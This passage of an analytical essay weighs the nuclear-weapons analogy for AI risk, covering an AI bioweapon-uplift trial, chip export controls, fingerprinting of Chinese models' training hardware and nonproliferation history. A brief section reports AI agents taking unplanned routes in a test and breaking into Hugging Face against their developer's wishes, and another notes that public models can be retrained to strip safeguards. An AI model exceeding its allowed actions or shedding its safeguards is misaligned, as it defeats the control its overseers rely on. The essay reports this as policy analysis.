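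Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, and they generally got further before failing. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

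The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and about 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial makes a huge effect unlikely but is compatible with a useful one. They also caution against treating the trial as a worst case, since the models were from mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours' training in using them.

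Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Companies have been reducing such mistakes, so the next trial might well come out differently, though a better chatbot would not help much if the AI group failed because of poor manual skill. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

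Most of the newer evidence comes from work on paper or on screen. A review from September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The AI company Reflection ran a trial of its own new model in which participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither its model nor the Chinese model it used for comparison gives novices material help. The trial had few participants, one of whom had an extreme result, so it can hardly support such a firm conclusion.

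Anthropic has reached a more worrying conclusion about its own models. It uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It said this second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

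Anthropic's judgement doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because it concerned models about a year newer and people who know a little more than the trial's novices did. But it is weaker evidence in one respect, because Anthropic assessed its own product. Outside reviewers writing for MCNAIR have urged the company to develop new tests for the higher level with other organisations and to let independent experts assess the risk.

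Well-resourced attackers are worth taking seriously because one has already attempted a biological attack. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, because the cult had grown a harmless strain used for vaccines. Two years later it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. The failed anthrax attack shows how hard it is to use biological weapons, even for people with money. But some of the cult's mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, which a good adviser could correct.

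The trial involved making a harmless virus in somebody else's laboratory. To kill a million people, an attacker would have to obtain something dangerous, produce enough of it and spread it, and the trial covered none of these steps. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that producing a live virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Governments can also strengthen their defences. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up work on vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

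### A bomb chooses nothing

The nuclear comparison understates the danger of AI in one respect, because an AI agent chooses its own next step. Maréchal rightly observed that nobody talks about bombs as if they made decisions, and a bomb in a bunker stays there unless somebody moves it. The agents in Zero Energy worked out a route that AISI had not planned, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face did something that nobody at OpenAI wanted. Neither group needed the human motives that Andreessen says machines lack.

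So far, the evidence that AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons concerns computers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run dangerous experiments unsupervised. It argues that the risk will depend mostly on what agents are allowed to do and how closely people supervise them.

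The ability to refuse requests can also make AI safer than a bomb, which works for whoever sets it off. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether agents built on seven leading models could use specialised biology software that normally takes an expert to run. The agents were good at picking the right program but unreliable at operating it. The most advanced closed models often refused the riskier tasks, or a filter blocked them. But refusals protect people only while the safeguards stay on, and AISI's tests show what the models can do without them.

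### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accept a nuclear comparison but think most people pick the wrong one. In a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that the threat from AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that may follow a nuclear war, when smoke from burning cities rises high enough to block sunlight for years and crops fail around the world.

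They object that comparing AI with the sudden effects of nuclear weapons repeats the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War, which made the arms race more dangerous. They would rather treat AI as a disruption of global systems, with effects that spread in complex and uncertain ways. In the part of the essay that Stanford FSI reproduces, they give examples of harms already under way: disinformation that makes people distrustful, social media algorithms that divide them, and synthetic media that weaken democracy and people's shared sense of what is real.

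Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's comparison with nuclear winter describes how AI would cause harm better than the usual comparison does, since both would harm most of their victims indirectly. It also allows for harm that builds up without a single catastrophic event. But nuclear winter is hardly a milder comparison. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, many times the number who would die in the explosions. In *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025), Ted Nordhaus and Mark Lynas, who has written a book on nuclear war, write that no other risk to human societies comes close to it. Distrust and polarisation are serious problems, but Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack would need to explain many more steps to show how they could lead to a famine.

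The steps in nuclear winter are also much better understood. Scientists can model smoke, sunlight and crops because these obey physical and biological laws, but nobody has a comparable model of how societies collapse when people stop believing what they see. Scientists still disagree about a good deal of nuclear winter. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether a nuclear war could stay small enough to avoid one, given that leaders might escalate the war.

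Nuclear winter is a reason not to dismiss indirect harm. Scientists did not publish the first detailed studies of the effect until 1983, 38 years after the first nuclear weapons were built, although governments had spent much of that time planning how to use them.

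## Whether AI can be controlled as nuclear material is

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him calling the sales a big mistake. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, extends the comparison by describing a seller who boasts that America is "winning" because Boeing made the missile casings.

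The Trump administration had attached conditions to Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many of these chips as it sold to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test them first. The H200 was also well behind Nvidia's best chip. Amodei still objected to the sales, because he thinks who gets powerful AI first depends largely on chips. He thinks a government that can keep a dangerous capability from a rival by withholding one physical thing should do so.

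In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a closer comparison in *Jensen Huang*, his interview with Huang, who ran Nvidia until November. Patel likened compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which the United States doesn't want to send abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". Patel had said he was playing devil's advocate and hadn't made up his mind about the exports, but the two argued about China for more than half an hour.

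### Can China manage without American chips?

Huang's argument went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic trained Mythos, its model with a gift for hacking, on a fairly ordinary amount of fairly ordinary hardware, and China has plenty of that.
2. Chinese factories can't make the newest chips, but the ones they can make are about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which companies trained most of today's models.
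3. Older chips use more electricity for the same work. China has electricity to spare, so it can connect four or ten times as many of them.
4. Better algorithms have done more for AI than better chips, and about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.
5. So a ban doesn't keep China from building dangerous AI. It gives the Chinese market to Huawei, and developers in other countries may later build on Huawei's chips too.

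Patel answered that the amount of compute still matters. He cited estimates that China produces about a tenth as much as the United States because export controls keep it from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. The heads of Chinese AI companies say that a lack of compute holds them back. More chips would let them train a better model sooner and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Timing matters too, because Anthropic reached this level of hacking ability first and could therefore hold Mythos back while American companies repaired their software.

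Huang said one might as well restrict electricity. He also said that Nvidia doesn't sell enriched uranium but "a chip that they can make themselves". That difference would matter, since withholding something achieves little if the buyer can make it. But the difference is smaller than Huang thought, because Pakistan and North Korea also made their own bomb material.

Patel found two of Huang's claims hard to reconcile. Huang said Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better, and also that China would build the same AI without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but not why better chips wouldn't improve their AI. Both claims can be true only if China already has all the compute it needs to do anything dangerous. Huang said it does, but Patel thinks no amount is enough and every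 extra chip helps a little.

Huang had an interest in the answer. He told Patel that China is about 40 per cent of the world's technology industry and that Nvidia had lost most of its share there. Amodei has an interest too, since Chinese companies compete with his company, Anthropic. But TechRadar reports that Nvidia has invested more than $10 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei was also attacking the business of one of his backers.

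Later events partly supported both sides. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely in foreign data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He may have been exaggerating, as companies do about rules they dislike, but he would have had little reason to complain if Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's.

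The Chinese government, though, had held up many of the chips Washington was willing to sell. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing evidently agrees with Huang that China can manage without American chips, or soon will. But its refusal undermines his plan to keep Chinese developers using American hardware by selling it to them.

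### Kilograms of plutonium and thousands of chips

A country that wants bomb-grade uranium has to separate two kinds of uranium atom that are chemically almost identical. The usual method is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast in a centrifuge, so that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the lighter, useful ones stay nearer the middle. One pass changes the mixture only a little, so a plant links thousands of centrifuges together. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant extracts it by dissolving the used fuel in acid.

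IAEA inspectors use a measure called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Such a threshold makes sense because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and because the amount of uranium doesn't grow in storage. Whatever enters a plant must leave it, stay inside or end up in the waste. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and aim to notice within about a month if enough bomb-ready material for one weapon goes missing.

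Even this accounting has gaps. In 2003 Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had yielded about 200 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than it should have, enough for 25 bombs by the agency's count. Officials later attributed most of the difference to poor estimates and measurements. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of building a bomb, but inspectors at a large plant have to detect small losses in a very large flow of plutonium.

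Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no input that can be controlled as nuclear material is. They describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They accept that advanced chips come closest to such an input. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, partly because export controls give them a good reason to try.

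The comparison between chips and uranium is stronger on supply than Horowitz and Kahn allow. They say nuclear technology depends on scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium is about as common as tin, and companies mine it on several continents. About a dozen countries can enrich it, while only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chips can be smuggled in a suitcase, but each of these machines is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million.

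The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, and the number keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 35,000 chips of the same kind in a year and about 4,400 in three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen like this, so AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

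These savings help the leading developers too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that a more efficient method lets a small developer match what was recently the best model, but also lets the developer with the most chips build an even better one. Controls on chips may therefore preserve the leaders' advantage even as less capable models spread.

Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear material than for AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how the United States supplies reactor fuel to other countries on condition that they don't enrich uranium themselves. The fuel isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so a buyer who wanted one would have to enrich it further, which inspectors can look for. AI chips and models have no civilian grade that is too weak for military use. The same system that helps a chemist design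 a drug may help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make fuel for power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to get nuclear weapons, also lets them enrich and reprocess if they say the purpose is peaceful. But although the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear material is blurred, inspectors at least have something to measure.

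### How chips got around the controls

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a nuclear inspector could say only that a country had diverted enough plutonium for between one and thirty bombs, we would conclude that he had lost track of it. The similarly wide range for chips suggests that they are not tracked nearly as well as nuclear material is meant to be.

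Better evidence appeared in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined open-weight models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nvidia may not export Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper, to China. The researchers concluded that six models released since April carried traces of Blackwell.

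The method depends on how training begins. A developer fills the model with random numbers, and the chip divides this job among its cores. Hopper chips have 132 cores and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the two produce different patterns of numbers. Traces of the pattern survive training, and anyone with the published weights can look for them. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it was right every time.

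This shows which chips produced the starting numbers, but only makes it likely that the same chips did the training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* adds that it doesn't reveal where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could apparently still rent Blackwell chips abroad legally at the time. Nuclear inspectors don't have to deal with this kind of renting, because plutonium can't be used remotely. But renting is easier to reverse than a sale, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer.

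The finding is a problem for both sides of the argument about chip exports. If the researchers are right, the controls failed to keep some of the best American chips from Chinese developers. But those developers would probably not have gone to the trouble of getting them if Huawei's chips were good enough.

It also shows that inspecting AI isn't hopeless. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant and test the dust for traces of enrichment, and the new method does something similar for a model. But it works only if the weights are public, and a developer could evade it by producing the model's starting numbers on a different chip.

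### Nine governments and a great many companies

Critics of the comparison sometimes overstate how effective nuclear controls are. Carl Robichaud, who directs funding for work on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy, wrote in Asterisk in 2023 that even countries of modest means can build the bomb if they are determined enough. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have it within about a decade. Only nine have it now, mainly because, in Robichaud's view, most governments decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

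Controls on material still mattered, because they made building a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive. But the United States and the Soviet Union also offered their allies protection on condition that they did not acquire one, and other countries feared sanctions or air strikes if they tried. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. Inspectors had no idea of the extent of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Robichaud concludes that supporters of AI rules shouldn't despair if the first ones are weak.

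His history partly supports people who want to control AI, since it shows that imperfect controls can work. But it also shows how much those controls depended on having only a few dozen governments to persuade. Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that AI has no such small group. They report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can download it and cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards, and governments can't use incentives such as military alliances to persuade each of those people to give it up.

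Klyman and Piliero are right about models that are already public, but AI is much less diffuse at the frontier, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models. They report that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's compute, so these two governments could have a great deal of control over who builds the next generation of models, though very little over who uses those already public.

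Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into rules about behaviour. Their examples include the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships stopped harassing each other at sea, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The naval agreement worked fairly well, partly because a captain can see what the other ship is doing. American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge within a few years. Most misuse of AI is more like hacking than dangerous sailing, so promises about it would be hard to check.

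### What a few months are worth

Governments that can't stop a capability from spreading may still be able to delay it. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the gap at about three months on average, and that December AISI estimated four to eight. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, say "at most a few months". These are estimates of general ability, and the gap may be wider in a particular skill. Haigh forecasts that open-weight models will catch up in hacking during 2027, which could mean anything from a few months to more than a year.

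A lead of a few months makes a noticeable difference in what AI models can do. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader can finish tasks about two thirds as long as the leader can, and a model eight months behind can finish tasks less than a third as long. The models that are behind also improve, but defenders with access to the leading model always have some warning of what the others will later be able to do.

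Three months is a sensible amount of time to fix one piece of software. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But a fix only protects the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. About two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt around a third of England's hospital trusts, because many of their computers still didn't have the fix. A similar head start on an AI hacker would help a bank with a good security team much more than it would help those hospitals.

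A few months help less in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Work on them could start only once scientists knew which virus they were fighting. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could start screening their orders sooner. Legislation takes even longer. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and by then the models it was first written for were long out of date.

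### Locking AI up or getting ready for it

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should spend those months on resilience. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They expect that, without a bottleneck like enriched uranium, a government trying the same with AI would need more and more power. It would start by controlling chips, then restrict open-weight models when it found people downloading them, then restrict access to commercial models, and eventually license what researchers may publish.

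They ask anyone who wants such measures to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, especially after the encryption controls of the 1990s, but it doesn't show that each step must lead to the next. The United States has restricted AI chips since 2022 and still lets companies publish model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the chip controls a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

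A better argument is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relies on keeping dangerous models scarce, one discovery that makes them much cheaper to train could suddenly undo years of work and leave the country with no other defence. Resilience fails more gradually, because a hospital that has fixed the flaws in its computers is safer whoever attacks it and whatever tool they use. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who find flaws in public systems. In biology, they want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

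They say this hasn't happened because resilience needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, and they think the US government is bad at that. By contrast, a president can restrict a company by signing an order, and voters like to see the people who created a risk carry the burden.

But this is also the weak point in their proposal. If governments are too slow to protect hospitals even with years of warning, a plan that gives them three months doesn't look safe either. Resilience takes time to build, and restrictions can provide some of that time, so the two policies are more complementary than the debate suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare, and that limits on access may help in the short run.

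### The case for controlling chips anyway

Most of these objections show that chip controls won't work for ever, but Amodei doesn't claim that they will. He calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. He also expects the decisive period in AI to fall within those years. On that view, chip controls that fail after five years will still have achieved their purpose, whereas nuclear controls have to last as long as anyone might want a bomb.

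A practical version of this policy would focus on ASML's machines, which are few, enormous and dependent on the company's engineers for maintenance. They resemble centrifuges more than uranium, and nuclear suppliers have restricted exports of enrichment equipment since the 1970s for much the same reason. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a town. Robichaud, who is cautious about most nuclear comparisons, thinks compute is probably AI's nearest equivalent to bomb material because people can locate and observe large clusters of chips.

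Controls on compute would also limit how many copies of a model a government or a criminal can run at once, even after the weights are public. Patel's remark about a million hackers and a thousand applies here. Open weights weaken this argument for controls less than they weaken the others.

Amodei said at Davos that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that on the same day Demis Hassabis put Chinese AI only months behind. If both are right, a lead of years in chips has produced a lead of only months in models, which is awkward for Amodei and roughly what Huang would predict. Chinese companies may have narrowed the gap partly by smuggling or renting American chips, so tighter controls might widen it, though nobody knows by how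 much.

Amodei's timing is also a guess. If the decisive period comes later than he expects, the controls will have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry in time for it. Export controls also don't stop an American company from publishing its models' weights. To keep a particular capability scarce, a government would have to restrain its own companies too, which is the step Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

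Chip controls can probably slow a rival state and limit the scale on which it uses AI, but they offer little protection against a small group that needs only one copy of a model that is already public.

### Hard to control and still dangerous

Even if AI can't be controlled like uranium, it doesn't follow that the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger, though some people draw that conclusion. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they still list catastrophic risk among the similarities. One of the differences they list, decentralisation, makes that risk harder to control.

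Biological weapons show that a technology can be just as deadly when control over it is very weak. The treaty that bans them has no inspectors, and laboratories can grow more of a bacterium from a tiny sample. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

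Weak control can even raise the danger, by letting more people hold a terrible capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. With nine holders, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about one in 110,000. With a million holders, it is about 63 per cent. This applies to AI only if models provide such a capability, and the evidence so far doesn't show that any public model gives people the means of mass killing. The difficulty of counting chips has no bearing on whether one does.

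Huang told Patel that China had already passed the amount of compute needed for the attacks Patel was worried about. If he is right, export controls are mostly pointless, but his argument is also less comforting than he made it sound, because a rival state can already build an AI that breaks into American software. Huang seemed to see this danger, because he said American and Chinese researchers needed to talk and try to agree on what not to use AI for.
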